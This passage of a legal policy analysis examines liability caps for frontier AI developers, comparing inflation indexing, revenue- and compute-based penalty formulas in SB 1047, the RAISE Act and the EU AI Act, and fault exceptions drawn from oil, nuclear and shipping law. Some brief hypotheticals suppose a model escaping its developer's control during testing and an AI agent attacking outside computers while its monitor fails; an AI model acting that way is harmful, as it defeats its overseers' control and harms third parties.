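Nuclear operators must contribute to a common pool if any American reactor has a sufficiently costly accident. In 1988 Congress set the maximum contribution at $63 million per reactor and told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to adjust it for inflation at least every five years. The maximum was $83.9 million before the 2003 adjustment (Nuclear Regulatory Commission, 2003). The 2008 adjustment raised it to $111.9 million (GAO, *Inflation Adjustments to the Price-Anderson Act Financial Protection Regulations*), and it rose again in 2013 and 2018. The latest adjustment raised it from $131.1 million to $158 million (Morgan Lewis, *Large Increases to Price-Anderson Act Secondary Layer Protection in Inflation Adjustments*, 2023).

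The table compares the four regimes. The third column shows what the original amount would have been in 2022 if it had followed the consumer price index.

| Regime | Original amount | Same value in 2022 | Actual amount in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, malpractice, noneconomic damages | $250,000 (1975) | $1.36 million | $350,000 for injury, $500,000 for death |
| Vaccine program, death benefit | $250,000 (1986) | $668,000 | $250,000 |
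| Offshore oil, damages other than cleanup | $75 million (1990) | $167.9 million | $167.8 million |
| Nuclear pool, maximum per reactor | $63 million (1988) | $156 million | $158 million |

The offshore and nuclear amounts end up in the same position, but the nuclear amount never fell more than a few years behind inflation. Both laws left the calculation to an agency, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (2008) described its part as "ministerial computations." The nuclear statute specifies the date from which each five-year period runs, while the oil statute requires adjustments to reflect "significant" increases. That wording may have made the duty easier to neglect, though two agencies are too few to be sure.

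Even the nuclear rule was incomplete at first, because the 1988 law indexed an operator's total contribution but not the most it had to pay in one year. That annual limit stayed at $10 million until Congress raised and indexed it in 2005. By 2003, an operator could therefore have taken more than eight years to pay its full contribution, compared with a little over six in 1988. Victims would have had a larger sum to claim from but might have waited longer for it.

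### Who has to act

Each way of updating a cap depends on a different party.

| Method | Who must act for the cap to keep its value |
|---|---|
| Automatic price indexation | Nobody, once the statute contains the formula |
| Adjustment by an agency | Officials, every few years |
| Scheduled steps | Nobody, unless inflation exceeds the forecast or the steps end |
| Formula tied to industry size | Companies that report their figures and whoever checks them |

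With fully automatic indexation, the statute would define the cap as the original amount multiplied by the change in a named price index. A court could calculate the cap even if every agency missed its deadline, and anyone who wanted it to shrink would have to persuade the legislature. The choice of index would still affect how fast the cap rises. One commenter on the 2014 offshore rule preferred a "chained" index, which usually rises more slowly because it accounts for consumers switching to cheaper goods. Because claims can take years, the law should also specify whether the cap depends on prices at the time of the disaster or of payment.

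Letting an agency adjust the cap can work, as the NRC has shown, but a legislature should plan for the possibility that the agency fails to act. It could have a formula take effect automatically if the agency misses a deadline.

Scheduled increases let everyone see future cap amounts, which may have made the increases easier to negotiate in California. But they rely on a guess about inflation. If prices rose 3 percent a year, a cap that rose 2 percent a year would lose about 18 percent of its real value over 20 years.

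A cap tied to industry size could rise with growth that a price index doesn't measure. If a law set the AI cap at 5 percent of frontier developers' combined yearly revenue, the cap would be $15 billion when revenue was $300 billion and $75 billion when it reached $1.5 trillion. Someone would have to decide which companies and sales counted, and the law should use revenue from before the disaster, because customers might leave afterwards. The cap would also fall if the industry shrank, even if its models remained just as dangerous. The nuclear pool has the same weakness, since its total falls when reactors close.

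For an AI cap, the safest minimum would be a formula in the statute that adjusts the amount for inflation without anyone having to act. Congress would still have to review the amount periodically, since the formula could not correct a bad starting figure.

### When a cap outgrows the insurance market

Insurers and developers could object that automatic increases might raise the cap above the amount of insurance available. If a law required developers to insure their whole liability up to a $15 billion cap, indexation at 3 percent a year would push the requirement above $20 billion within ten years. Trout thinks $20 billion is about the most coverage any company can buy today, so a developer that couldn't meet the requirement might have to stop operating.

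This objection is much weaker against price indexation than against a formula tied to the size of a fast-growing industry, because insurers' capital and premiums also tend to rise with prices over time. In either case, a legislature can index the liability limit without indexing the insurance requirement. The nuclear rules similarly set the first layer at the maximum commercial insurance available, which was $300 million in 2003, and adjust the contributions above it for inflation.

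Offshore law also sets the liability cap separately from the amount companies must show they can pay. That amount ranges from $35 million to $150 million, depending on the size of the spill a company could cause. The Bureau of Ocean Energy Management expected the 78.2 percent increase in the cap in 2014 to have little effect on premiums, partly because insurers' exposure was limited to the amounts companies had to show they could pay.

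The separation protects the supply of insurance, but it leaves victims relying on the company's own money for damage its insurance doesn't cover. The offshore limit of $167.8 million is now higher than the largest amount regulators can require a company to show it can pay. If a company with $35 million of cover and few other assets caused damage up to the limit, almost $133 million would have to come from the trust fund or go unpaid.

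## Caps and penalties tied to revenue or training compute

Indexing a cap to inflation preserves its real value, but the cap won't grow with the AI industry or the power of its models. A cap based on a developer's revenue, or on the cost of the computing power (compute) used to train its models, might grow with them.

Legislatures have written formulas tied to revenue or training compute into AI bills, mainly to set the maximum penalty a government can collect when a developer breaks a safety law. A cap on damages, by contrast, limits what victims can collect. California's SB 1047, for example, based its penalties on compute but let the state's attorney general seek uncapped damages and punitive damages separately. The penalties would have gone into a state law enforcement fund.

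### The penalty formulas

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) capped the penalty for a first violation at 10 percent of the cost of the compute used to train the model, and at 30 percent for later violations. These penalties applied only if a violation caused injury, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. The bill calculated the cost of compute from average cloud prices at the time of training, so a developer with cheaper data centers of its own could not claim a lower figure.

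The bill covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million to train, so the maximum penalty for a newly trained model was at least about $10 million. It also covered some models made by fine-tuning (further training) a covered model at a cost of more than $10 million. The penalty clause did not specify whether the cost of the original training counted toward the maximum for these fine-tuned models. For a company that spent $20 million fine-tuning a $1 billion model, the maximum could have been either $2 million or $102 million.

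SB 1047 passed the legislature in August 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Its successor, SB 53, has no percentage formula. Its penalties depend on severity, up to $1 million per violation (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

As introduced in March 2025, the New York State Assembly's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), known as the RAISE Act, also set maximum penalties as a percentage, 5 percent of the compute cost of all the developer's frontier models for a first violation and 15 percent for later ones. The developer would report that cost itself. The Assembly text that passed in June instead set the maximums at $10 million and $30 million, which is what SB 1047's 10 and 30 percent would come to for a model that cost $100 million. Amendments negotiated with Governor Kathy Hochul then cut the maximums to $1 million and $3 million, according to Davis Wright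 Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025).

Under *Article 101* of the EU AI Act, the European Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose AI model up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The percentage sets the cap once turnover passes €500 million. The provider must have broken the rules intentionally or negligently, and the fine must reflect the nature, gravity and duration of the violation. The EU's Court of Justice can raise or lower the fine.

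The table applies these formulas to a developer that earns $50 billion a year, spent $1 billion training the model in question and has spent $3 billion training all its frontier models.

| Text | Basis of the maximum | First violation | Later violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Compute cost of one model | $100 million | $300 million |
| RAISE Act, March 2025 | Compute cost of all frontier models | $150 million | $450 million |
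| RAISE Act, June 2025 | Fixed | $10 million | $30 million |
| RAISE Act, as amended | Fixed | $1 million | $3 million |
| SB 53 | Fixed | $1 million | $1 million |
| EU AI Act, Article 101 | Worldwide turnover | $1.5 billion | $1.5 billion |

A large enough penalty can make up for some of the deterrence that a damage cap removes. In the worked example, a $15 billion cap made a $10 million testing program worth only $7.5 million a year to the developer. Suppose that skipping the program broke a safety rule and gave the developer a 1 in 10 chance each year of paying the maximum penalty. A maximum of $25 million or more would then make the program worth buying. The EU maximum would be more than enough, while the $1 million maximum in SB 53 would add only $100,000 a year to the developer's expected costs. SB 1047's $100 million would also be enough at those odds, but the odds would be lower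 because the bill required harm or an imminent threat first.

In *RTFB* (2025), a commentary on the June version of the RAISE Act, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz noted that the fines would not grow if an incident cost billions of dollars. He still supported the bill as a transparency measure, and presumed that a developer responsible for an actual catastrophe would have bigger problems than the fine.

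### Why the compute formulas disappeared

The public record only partly explains why California moved from SB 1047's compute-based penalties to SB 53's $1 million maximum. In his veto message, Newsom objected to regulating models according to their cost and size instead of their actual risks. That objection concerned which models SB 1047 covered, so a legislature could accept it and still base penalties on compute. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* calls the old penalties "steep" and counts the $1 million maximum among the changes that narrowed the bill and satisfied some critics. A California State Assembly committee analysis also lists a cut in SB 53's maximum penalty from $10 million among the bill's amendments.

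Neither 2025 New York text gives a reason for replacing the percentages. The June text also dropped an annual independent audit and the duty to report total compute costs to the attorney general. Without that report, there would have been no figure to apply the percentages to, so the changes may be connected, though this is an inference.

The later changes are easier to explain. The law firm Jones Walker reports that Hochul wanted "a unified benchmark" with California, so the law came to define large developers by revenue instead of compute spending. Davis Wright Tremaine says she reportedly preferred a flat $1 million penalty, which would have matched California's exactly. By then, the percentage formula had already been gone for months. Nothing in these texts indicates that anyone tested a compute-based penalty and found that it failed.

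### Revenue

A legislature could borrow either base for a cap on damages. If it capped a developer's liability at 30 percent of annual revenue, the cap would rise from $1.5 billion to $15 billion as revenue grew from $5 billion to $50 billion. Victims of event B, the $40 billion loss, would recover 3.75 cents per dollar of loss at the start and 37.5 cents at the end. The developer's incentive to prevent that event would also grow tenfold, even if the model was equally dangerous throughout.

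The main argument for using revenue is that it reflects what a company can pay. The link is fairly loose for AI developers, because investors often fund them long before customers do. The developer in the worked example could have $60 billion of reachable assets while earning only $5 billion a year. A $1.5 billion cap would then put more than 97 percent of those assets out of victims' reach.

The mismatch is worst before a model goes on sale. A criminal group could steal an unreleased model, or the model could escape its developer's control during testing. If the developer had no other sales, a cap of 30 percent of revenue would be zero, so the developer would owe nothing.

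California and New York already have a version of this gap in their penalties. Both define a large frontier developer as one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the preceding calendar year. California's SB 53 also requires smaller frontier developers to publish a basic transparency report and disclose serious incidents, but its civil penalties apply only to large ones. The New York State Assembly's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as later amended, limits its penalties in the same way. A start-up with no large affiliate could therefore spend $2 billion on training and face no penalty under these provisions until the year after its revenue first exceeded $500 million. The June 2025 version of the RAISE Act would have covered that start-up because it counted spending on compute.

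A revenue formula also has to specify whose revenue counts. Suppose a technology company has annual revenue of $400 billion, including $4 billion from selling access to its AI models. A 30 percent cap would be $120 billion if based on the whole group's revenue and $1.2 billion if based only on revenue from the models. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #11* reads Article 101 as referring to group turnover, which would make this company's maximum fine $12 billion instead of $120 million.

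Group revenue is a better basis for a cap than product revenue because it is closer to what the whole company can pay and easier to verify. Using product revenue would invite disputes about, for example, how much of a search engine's advertising income came from the model behind it, and the company would control most of the evidence.

But a high cap based on group revenue helps victims only if they can reach the group's money. If a subsidiary with $1 billion of assets owned the model and the parent company was not liable, a $120 billion cap would not increase what victims could collect. SB 1047 and the first version of the RAISE Act tried to address this by directing courts to hold affiliated companies jointly liable if the companies had purposely and unreasonably structured themselves to limit liability and that structure would frustrate recovery.

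In the worked example, a revenue-based cap would barely discourage sales. Each extra dollar of revenue raises the cap by 30 cents, but the developer would pay those 30 cents only in event B or event C, the $1 trillion loss. The combined chance of the two is 11 in 10,000 a year, so the extra dollar would add about three hundredths of a cent to the developer's expected liability.

### Training compute

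A developer knows what it spent on training before it releases a model, even if it has never sold anything, so an insurer could calculate a compute-based cap in advance. Training cost also gives some indication of a model's capability, since larger training runs have generally produced more capable models.

But that relationship changes over time. Suppose the law set the cap at ten times a model's training cost. A model that cost $1 billion to train would have a $10 billion cap. If another developer later trained an equally capable model for $100 million, its cap would be $1 billion. Victims of event B would then recover 2.5 cents per dollar of loss instead of 25 cents, although the second model could do just as much damage.

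SB 1047 would not have covered the cheaper model, because the bill applied only to models that cost more than $100 million. The law firm Foley & Lardner, apparently writing in 2024, put the cost of 10²⁶ operations at about $100 million, so the bill's cost and compute tests were roughly equivalent at the time, but they would have diverged if compute became cheaper. A commenter on Mowshowitz's post noticed the same weakness in the June RAISE Act, under which a developer could have spent $99 million on 10²⁶ operations and stayed outside the main definition. The amended law dropped the cost test and kept the compute test, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

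A cap based on training operations instead of dollars would not fall as chips get cheaper. But better training methods can also reduce the number of operations needed to reach a given level of capability, and each such improvement would lower the cap for models at that level.

Distillation, in which a developer uses a large model's output to train a smaller one, is the extreme case. The June version of the RAISE Act covered distilled models with "similar or equivalent capabilities" if they cost more than $5 million. If the cap were ten times training cost, a $6 million distilled copy of a $1 billion model would have a $60 million cap. The amended law no longer covers distilled models as a separate category.

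Legislators must also decide which compute to count, which is difficult. The March version of the RAISE Act defined compute cost as the cost of the compute "used in training a model", while the June version counted only the final training run. Suppose a developer spent $500 million on failed runs, $1 billion on the final run and $1.5 billion on later training that made the model better at writing software. A cap at ten times cost would be $10 billion under the June definition and $30 billion if all the training counted. The 10²⁶-operation threshold in SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act includes compute used for fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and other material modifications. A compute-based cap should include it too, because later training can add dangerous abilities.

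None of these definitions includes the compute used to run a model for customers. A model with a thousand users would have the same cap as one with a hundred million if both took the same compute to train, though the more widely used model has far more opportunities to cause harm. Training compute therefore leaves out much of what Shavell calls the activity level.

A compute-based cap could also slightly discourage safety work. If a developer retrained a model to remove a dangerous ability, each dollar spent on compute would raise the developer's cap by $10 and, in the worked example, its expected liability by about 1.1 cents a year. That increase is small enough to ignore in most cases. A legislature could exclude safety training from the cap calculation, but this could lead to disputes over what qualifies.

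Outsiders may find compute harder to check than revenue. SB 1047 and both 2025 versions of the RAISE Act relied on the developer's own reasonable assessment of whether a model crossed the cost threshold. A developer gains from understating its costs under a threshold only if it is close to the line, whereas every developer would gain from doing so under a cap proportional to cost. When California's Department of Technology recommends changes to SB 53's definitions, the law requires it to consider how early and how simply a developer can tell whether it is covered, and whether others can verify the answer. These are also good tests for a cap formula. Compute does well on how early the answer is available, while audited group revenue does well on simplicity and verifiability.

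### Limits based on a ship's tonnage

Shipping law has long tied liability to the size of the ship that causes the harm. The main international treaty on shipowners' liability sets limits by gross tonnage, a measure of a ship's internal volume. Since 2015, the limit for property claims has been 1.51 million special drawing rights (SDRs, a unit based on several major currencies) for ships of up to 2,000 tons. For larger ships, it rises by 604 SDRs for each additional ton up to 30,000, by 453 for each ton from there up to 70,000, and by 302 for each ton after that.

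A ship of 100,000 tons therefore has a property limit of about 45.6 million SDRs, or somewhat more than $60 million. A ship twice as large has a limit of 75.8 million SDRs, only 66 percent higher. Claims for death and injury have a separate limit, twice as high.

Tonnage has practical advantages over revenue and training compute as a basis for liability caps. An official certificate records it before the ship sails, so insurers know the figure when they write the policy. The owner can't easily change it, and it doesn't depend on how much the ship earned last year or on whether shipyards have become cheaper.

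Tonnage is still a crude measure of danger, because a small tanker full of chemicals can do more damage than a much larger ship carrying grain. Shipping law deals with this partly by setting different limits for different cargoes. A separate treaty on oil pollution limits liability for a spill from a 100,000-ton tanker to about 64.5 million SDRs. An AI law could similarly set a higher cap for models that tests show to have dangerous abilities, such as giving expert help with biological weapons. The law would need to require independent testers, because a developer would save money if its model did badly on those tests.

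The United States never joined the general treaty. Under an 1851 statute, a shipowner can ask to limit its liability to the value of the ship after the accident plus the payment due for the voyage, with an extra amount per ton for deaths and injuries if that value is too low. In March 2024 the container ship *Dali* destroyed the Francis Scott Key Bridge in Baltimore and killed six workers. Its owner and manager asked a federal court to limit their liability to about $43.7 million, which they calculated by subtracting salvage and repair costs from a value of up to $90 million. Replacing the bridge was likely to cost well over $1 billion.

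Under the American rule, the more an accident damages the ship, the lower the limit. A limit based on tonnage avoids this defect, as would an AI cap based on revenue from the year before the disaster.

### Whether any base tracks expected harm

Revenue reflects how widely customers use a model, so it is probably a reasonable guide to how often ordinary accidents happen. Training compute is a better guide to what a model might be able to do, and so to the size of the worst loss. Neither measure reflects how careful the developer is. If two developers had the same revenue and training compute, but one was half as likely to cause each harmful event, that developer would cause half the expected harm and have the same cap.

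This matters less for a cap than it might seem, because the careful developer would still have to pay half as often and so would expect to pay half as much. A legislature that wants to preserve incentives should focus mainly on the largest loss the developer could pay for. In the worked example, the developer has $60 billion of assets and could cause a $40 billion loss, so the cap would have to be at least $40 billion. That would be 80 percent of its $50 billion revenue, not 30 percent.

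Expected harm matters much more for an annual fee, such as a compute-based charge for government cover. A careful developer and a careless one using the same compute would pay the same fee, so neither would save money by taking more precautions.

A penalty should outweigh what the developer gains by breaking the rule. If skipping a test saves $10 million and the chance of being penalized is 1 in 10, the penalty has to exceed $100 million whatever the company's size. Revenue is still somewhat relevant, since a developer with more customers usually gains more by releasing a model a month early. Revenue is therefore a sensible base for the EU's fines, even though it would be a poor guide to the damage a model could do.

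### Floors, averages and "whichever is higher"

A legislature can combine the two bases so that each offsets the other's weakness. The table compares caps of 30 percent of revenue, ten times training cost, and the higher of the two with a $5 billion minimum.

| Developer | 30 percent of revenue | Ten times training cost | Higher of the two, with a $5 billion floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 billion revenue, $1 billion model | $15 billion | $10 billion | $15 billion |
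| $50 billion revenue, $100 million model | $15 billion | $1 billion | $15 billion |
| No revenue, $1 billion model | $0 | $10 billion | $10 billion |
| No revenue, $6 million distilled model | $0 | $60 million | $5 billion |

The combined rule removes the worst results. Article 101 already has this structure, although its €15 million floor is far too low to serve as a cap on damages. The US Oil Pollution Act, as passed in 1990, also used it, limiting liability for a tanker of more than 3,000 tons to $1,200 per ton or $10 million, whichever was greater. Without the minimum, the limit for a 5,000-ton tanker would have been $6 million.

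If an amendment changed "higher" to "lower" and removed the floor, the cap for the developer with $50 billion of revenue and a $100 million model would fall from $15 billion to $1 billion, and both developers without revenue would owe nothing.

Averages over several years are less useful because they keep the cap low while an industry is growing quickly, though they do smooth out an unusually bad year. If a developer's revenue rose from $5 billion to $20 billion to $50 billion over three years, a cap at 30 percent of the average would be $7.5 billion, compared with $15 billion based on the latest year alone. Using the highest of the last three years would also set the cap at $15 billion, and would keep it there for up to two years if revenue then collapsed. The cap would still be too low for a developer whose sales have only just begun, so the formula also needs a floor or a compute-based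 alternative.

A floor raises what a small developer owes without giving it more money to pay. If the start-up with the distilled model had $200 million of assets and no insurance, its victims would recover at most $200 million, even under a $5 billion cap. For a company like that, the size of the cap matters less than whether the law requires someone else to pay what it can't.

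## Exceptions that lift a cap for serious fault or safety violations

A cap protects a reckless developer as much as a careful one, whether the law sets it in dollars or ties it to revenue or compute. To address this, legislatures often add a cap-lifting exception, which makes the liable party owe the whole loss if it was seriously at fault or broke safety rules. Drafters have to decide how serious the fault must be, whose fault counts as the company's, and who has to prove it.

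### Degrees of fault

The breach of a safety rule is the easiest trigger to meet because claimants don't have to show how careless the company was. They have to show that it broke a legal requirement and, usually, that the breach helped cause the harm.

Gross negligence is harder to prove. In deciding who was at fault for the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana (2014) defined it as an extreme departure from the care that the circumstances required, or a failure to take even slight care. The judge rejected BP's argument that a company must also have been aware of the risk, but acknowledged that American courts define the term in many ways. An AI statute should therefore include its own definition.

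A company is reckless if it goes ahead despite knowing, or having reason to know, facts that reveal a high degree of danger. Under the definition the court used, it can be reckless even if it doesn't realize how great the danger is, as long as a reasonable person with the same facts would.

The strictest trigger for lifting a cap is intent to cause harm. Hardly any AI developer would intend a catastrophe, so a cap that lifted only for intent would almost never lift. Illinois SB 3444 would have withheld its immunity for either intent or recklessness.

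Gross negligence is a better standard than recklessness for rare disasters. Suppose the developer in the worked example could halve the probability of event B, the $40 billion loss, with a software fix that costs $100,000 a year. Skipping the fix would save that money but add $20 million a year in expected harm. A court could call that an extreme departure from reasonable care, even though the yearly chance of disaster was only 1 in 1,000. Recklessness would be harder to establish because it requires a substantially higher probability of harm than ordinary negligence does.

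### The exceptions in the Oil Pollution Act

Under the Oil Pollution Act (text on govinfo), a company loses its liability limit if gross negligence, wilful misconduct or the violation of a federal safety, construction or operating rule was a proximate cause of the spill (one close enough for the law to count). The fault can be that of the company or of its employee, agent or contractor. The company also loses the limit if it fails to report a spill it knows about or refuses reasonable cooperation with the cleanup. An AI law could usefully copy the reporting condition, since a developer that hides an incident may prevent others from containing it.

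The Act does not specify who must prove an exception. A neighboring section expressly requires the company to prove certain defenses, so a court might infer that claimants must prove the exceptions.

The exception for rule violations can remove almost the whole cap if a rule is too broad. One federal rule required the cement in an offshore well to prevent any release of fluids into the sea. In 2012 the judge in the Deepwater Horizon case refused to let a breach of this rule lift the cap, because the rule was equivalent to a ban on oil spills. In 2014 he reversed himself and found that the failed cementing program was a proximate cause of the spill.

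An AI law would have the same problem if it lifted the cap for breaking a general duty to prevent catastrophic harm. Every catastrophe would arguably break that duty, so the cap would never apply. The rules whose violation lifts a cap should require specific precautions, such as testing a model for hacking ability before release.

### Deepwater Horizon

On 20 April 2010, workers on the Deepwater Horizon rig were about to replace the heavy drilling mud in BP's well with seawater. The mud was holding back oil and gas, so they first ran a pressure test to check that the cement had sealed the well. The results were contradictory, which meant the test had failed, but BP's supervisor on the rig declared it a success. About an hour later, a BP engineer in Houston told him, in effect, that the test could not have succeeded. When their call ended, they had about 36 minutes to stop the work before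 oil and gas rose past the valves meant to seal the well. Neither ordered a new test. The explosion that followed killed 11 people.

At a hearing that October, BP's lawyer did not deny that the company might rely on the Act's $75 million limit, Courthouse News reported. Within days, BP (2010) told the court in writing that it waived the limit, while denying gross negligence. It had already paid claims worth many times the limit. Insurance Journal (2010) reported that BP had also set up a $20 billion compensation fund under pressure from the Obama administration. To secure the fund, BP (2010) pledged a share of the production from several of its Gulf oil and gas fields.

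BP probably gave up little by waiving its liability cap, because a contractor's violation of a single federal rule could have removed the cap anyway. Still, a legislature can't count on companies to waive a cap. Transocean, whose crew operated the rig, and BP's partners Anadarko and MOEX had not expressly waived theirs when BP did.

In September 2014 the court found BP grossly negligent, partly because the burden of repeating the test was so small compared with the foreseeable harm. It also found the two employees reckless, so the result did not depend on its definition of gross negligence. As an alternative ground, it held that a series of BP's lesser mistakes added up to gross negligence, and called three of those decisions profit-driven. It assigned 67 percent of the fault to BP, 30 percent to Transocean and 3 percent to Halliburton, the cement contractor. BP asked for amended findings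 or a new trial, but the court refused that November (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana, 2015).

Because of the waiver, the finding did not affect the $75 million limit, but it raised the maximum penalty under the Clean Water Act from $1,100 to as much as $4,300 for each barrel spilled. Breslow (2014) reported in *Judge* that BP could face up to $18 billion in fines. In January 2015 the court put the spill at 3.19 million barrels, which lowered the maximum to about $13.7 billion, compared with $3.5 billion for ordinary negligence.

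BP settled later that year for a penalty of $5.5 billion, according to the Justice Department. That was $2 billion more than the maximum for ordinary negligence, so the finding had a large effect even though the court never set a penalty.

The settlement totaled $20.8 billion, including $5.9 billion for state and local governments (Mufson, 2015). A Justice Department fact sheet lists $8.1 billion for damage to natural resources, a kind of loss the limit would have applied to. That amount alone was 108 times the limit. By 2018 BP put its total costs from the spill at about $65 billion, above the $41 billion estimate that the Congressional Research Service cited in 2011.

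The case also shows that a company's liability can depend on which employees were at fault. The two BP employees' recklessness was enough to raise the Clean Water Act penalty. But under the maritime law that applied in Louisiana, punitive damages required fault by a policy-making official or in corporate policy, and neither man made policy. The judge thought their conduct deserved punitive damages and wrote that who had to interpret the pressure test "should have little legal significance," but he could not hold BP liable for them.

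That reasoning applies equally to an engineer who switches off a safeguard on a frontier model. If only executives' decisions could lift a cap, a developer could keep its liability capped by leaving dangerous decisions to junior staff.

### The 1851 Act and the Dali

The US Limitation of Liability Act of 1851 ties a shipowner's liability limit to the ship's value after the accident. Claimants must first prove that negligence or an unseaworthy ship caused the loss. The owner then keeps the limit only if it proves it had no "privity or knowledge" of the fault. For a company, the test covers what its managers knew and what they should have known. Ordinary negligence is enough to lift the limit if managers were involved in it.

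Transocean lost its protection this way after the Deepwater Horizon spill, although the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana found it merely negligent. The rig had an automatic system for sealing the well in an emergency, but Transocean had not replaced one of the system's batteries since November 2007, despite its own policy of changing them every year. The manufacturer had warned about batteries two months before the blowout. Transocean also knew that its crews lacked training in directing gas away from the rig.

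The case over the *Dali*, the ship that destroyed Baltimore's Key Bridge, raised the same question. Federal investigators traced the ship's first blackout to a loose wire. gCaptain's *Record $2.25 Billion Settlement Reached in Baltimore Key Bridge Collapse Case* reports that prosecutors allege the ship's manager, Synergy Marine, knowingly used a fuel pump that could not restart automatically after a blackout, which contributed to a second loss of power. MarineLink's *Historic Settlement Finalized for Dali Allision with Francis Scott Key Bridge* reports that the charges also include failing to report a known hazard and making false statements. Proof that Synergy's managers knew about the pump could have removed the company's limit on liability.

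It was also unclear whether Synergy could use the limit. Mondaq's *Without Limits* explains that the Act protects a manager only if the manager controls the ship much as an owner would. An AI cap would need a similar restriction, because a developer's parent company or cloud provider might also claim its protection.

Maryland settled with the ship's owner and manager for $2.25 billion in an agreement finalized in May 2026. That was 51 times the $43.7 million limit the companies had sought, but about half the lowest estimate for replacing the bridge.

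Other claimants were still waiting for a trial on the limit, which Judge James Bredar had scheduled for 1 June. In May he refused to postpone it, according to The Maritime Executive's *Dali Civil Trial to Begin June 1 After Judge Denies Motion*. The companies had told him that a dozen employees and crew members would not come to the United States to testify because they feared detention. A test based on what managers knew depends heavily on testimony from witnesses like these.

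The remaining claims were delayed again in June. By late August, claimants had settled or withdrawn all but 10 of 54 claims. On 25 August Bredar dismissed most of the remaining claims for economic loss, as The Maritime Executive's *Judge Dismisses Most of Remaining Dali Civil Damage Claims* reports. He relied on the maritime version of the economic loss rule. Simpson (2026), in *Judge Throws Out Bulk of Economic Claims Over Baltimore Bridge Tragedy*, confirms that Bredar agreed with the owner and manager. No decision on privity or knowledge had yet been reported, so apparently no court has decided whether the limit applied.

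### The shipping convention

The international convention that caps shipowners' liability by tonnage makes the cap much harder to break. Under Article 4, claimants must prove that the loss resulted from the shipowner's personal act or omission, and that the owner either intended such a loss or acted recklessly, knowing that such a loss would probably result. For a company, a "personal" act generally means one by the people who direct it, so a captain's recklessness does not count.

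The governments that negotiated the 1976 convention accepted this test in exchange for higher limits. Courts have rarely lifted those limits since. An English court did so in 2016 in the *Atlantik Confidence* case, after finding that the ship's owner had arranged for the crew to sink it.

Under the convention, the property limit for a ship the size of the *Dali* would be roughly $60 million. Maryland would have had little chance of breaking that limit and little leverage to negotiate a settlement in the billions.

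| Law | Fault that lifts the limit | Whose fault counts | Who must prove it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oil Pollution Act | Gross negligence, wilful misconduct or breach of a federal safety rule | The company, its employees, agents and contractors | Not specified |
| 1851 Act | Negligence or an unseaworthy ship | Managers who knew or should have known | Claimants prove the fault, and the owner proves its managers' lack of knowledge |
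| Shipping convention | Intent, or recklessness with knowledge that the loss would probably result | The people who direct the company | Claimants |

The convention's test would be a poor choice for AI because it would keep the cap in place even after some of the worst decisions a developer could make. Suppose a developer's chief executive knowingly released a model with a 1 in 100 chance of causing event B within a year, ten times the risk in the worked example. A disaster would still be unlikely, so the chief executive would not have known that the loss would *probably* result, and the cap would still apply.

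### How an exception changes incentives

Suppose the developer in the worked example has a $15 billion cap that a court would lift for gross negligence. If q is the probability that a court would make that finding after event B, the developer's expected payment for the event is:

q × $40 billion + (1 − q) × $15 billion

The result is $30 billion when q is 0.6 and $20 billion when q is 0.2. Since event B has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year, lowering q from 0.6 to 0.2 is worth $10 million a year to the developer, even if doing so doesn't make the disaster less likely.

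The exception restores some of the incentive that the cap removes. With an absolute cap, halving the probability of event B would save the developer $7.5 million a year. With the exception, it would save $10 million if q stayed at 0.2 and $15 million if q stayed at 0.6. Under uncapped liability, it would save $20 million. With the exception, a precaution that halved the probability and also lowered q from 0.6 to 0.2 would save $20 million, which equals the expected harm it prevents.

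The danger is that a developer can lower q more cheaply with paperwork. Suppose q starts at 0.6 and the developer can buy either or both of two measures. The first is a $12 million precaution that halves the probability of event B without affecting q. The second is a $3 million set of compliance records that lowers q to 0.2 without making anything safer. The table shows the yearly costs in millions of dollars.

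| Choice | Spending | Expected liability for event B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| Precaution only | 12 | 15 | 27 |
| Records only | 3 | 20 | 23 |
| Both | 15 | 10 | 25 |

The developer would buy the precaution if it were the only option. When the records are also available, the developer buys only the records, and society loses a precaution that would have prevented $20 million of expected harm for $12 million.

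A court found BP grossly negligent even though the company had a formal system for preventing major accidents, which the court did not find defective. The court could judge BP's conduct against a pressure test that everyone agreed had failed. AI developers have fewer such tests, so a judge might have to rely more on the developer's own account of what counted as careful.

A clear safety rule can give a developer a much stronger incentive. Suppose a court would certainly lift the cap if the developer broke a testing rule, and would leave it in place otherwise. If obeying the rule halved the probability of event B, the developer's expected liability would fall from $40 million to $7.5 million a year. The developer would therefore pay up to $32.5 million a year to comply, although compliance would prevent only $20 million of harm. This is useful when the rule is good, but would make a badly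 chosen rule expensive.

### Three AI cases

Suppose a law requires developers to test whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon, and a developer skips the test. The model later causes event B by hacking computers. The test would not have revealed the model's hacking ability, so under the Oil Pollution Act's approach the cap would still apply. The Deepwater Horizon court similarly called Halliburton's conduct over the cement egregious, including its destruction of computer simulations after the accident, but assigned no fault for it because the unstable cement had not caused the blowout. A regulator could still fine the AI developer for breaking the testing rule.

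Causation is less obvious if the developer skipped a hacking test. The developer could argue that the test might have missed the problem, and there would be no results to disprove this. To keep the developer from benefiting from the missing evidence, a statute could presume that the test would have found the danger it was designed to detect, unless the developer proved otherwise.

A known but unrepaired safeguard failure resembles Transocean's old battery. Suppose a monitoring system is meant to stop an AI agent that attacks outside computers. In March, staff discover that it fails when the system is busy. Two engineers could repair it in a week, but the developer puts the work off. In September, an agent causes event B while the monitor is down. A court could well find gross negligence, because the repair would have taken so little work compared with the danger. If the only remedy had been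 to withdraw the model for six months, the developer would have a better argument.

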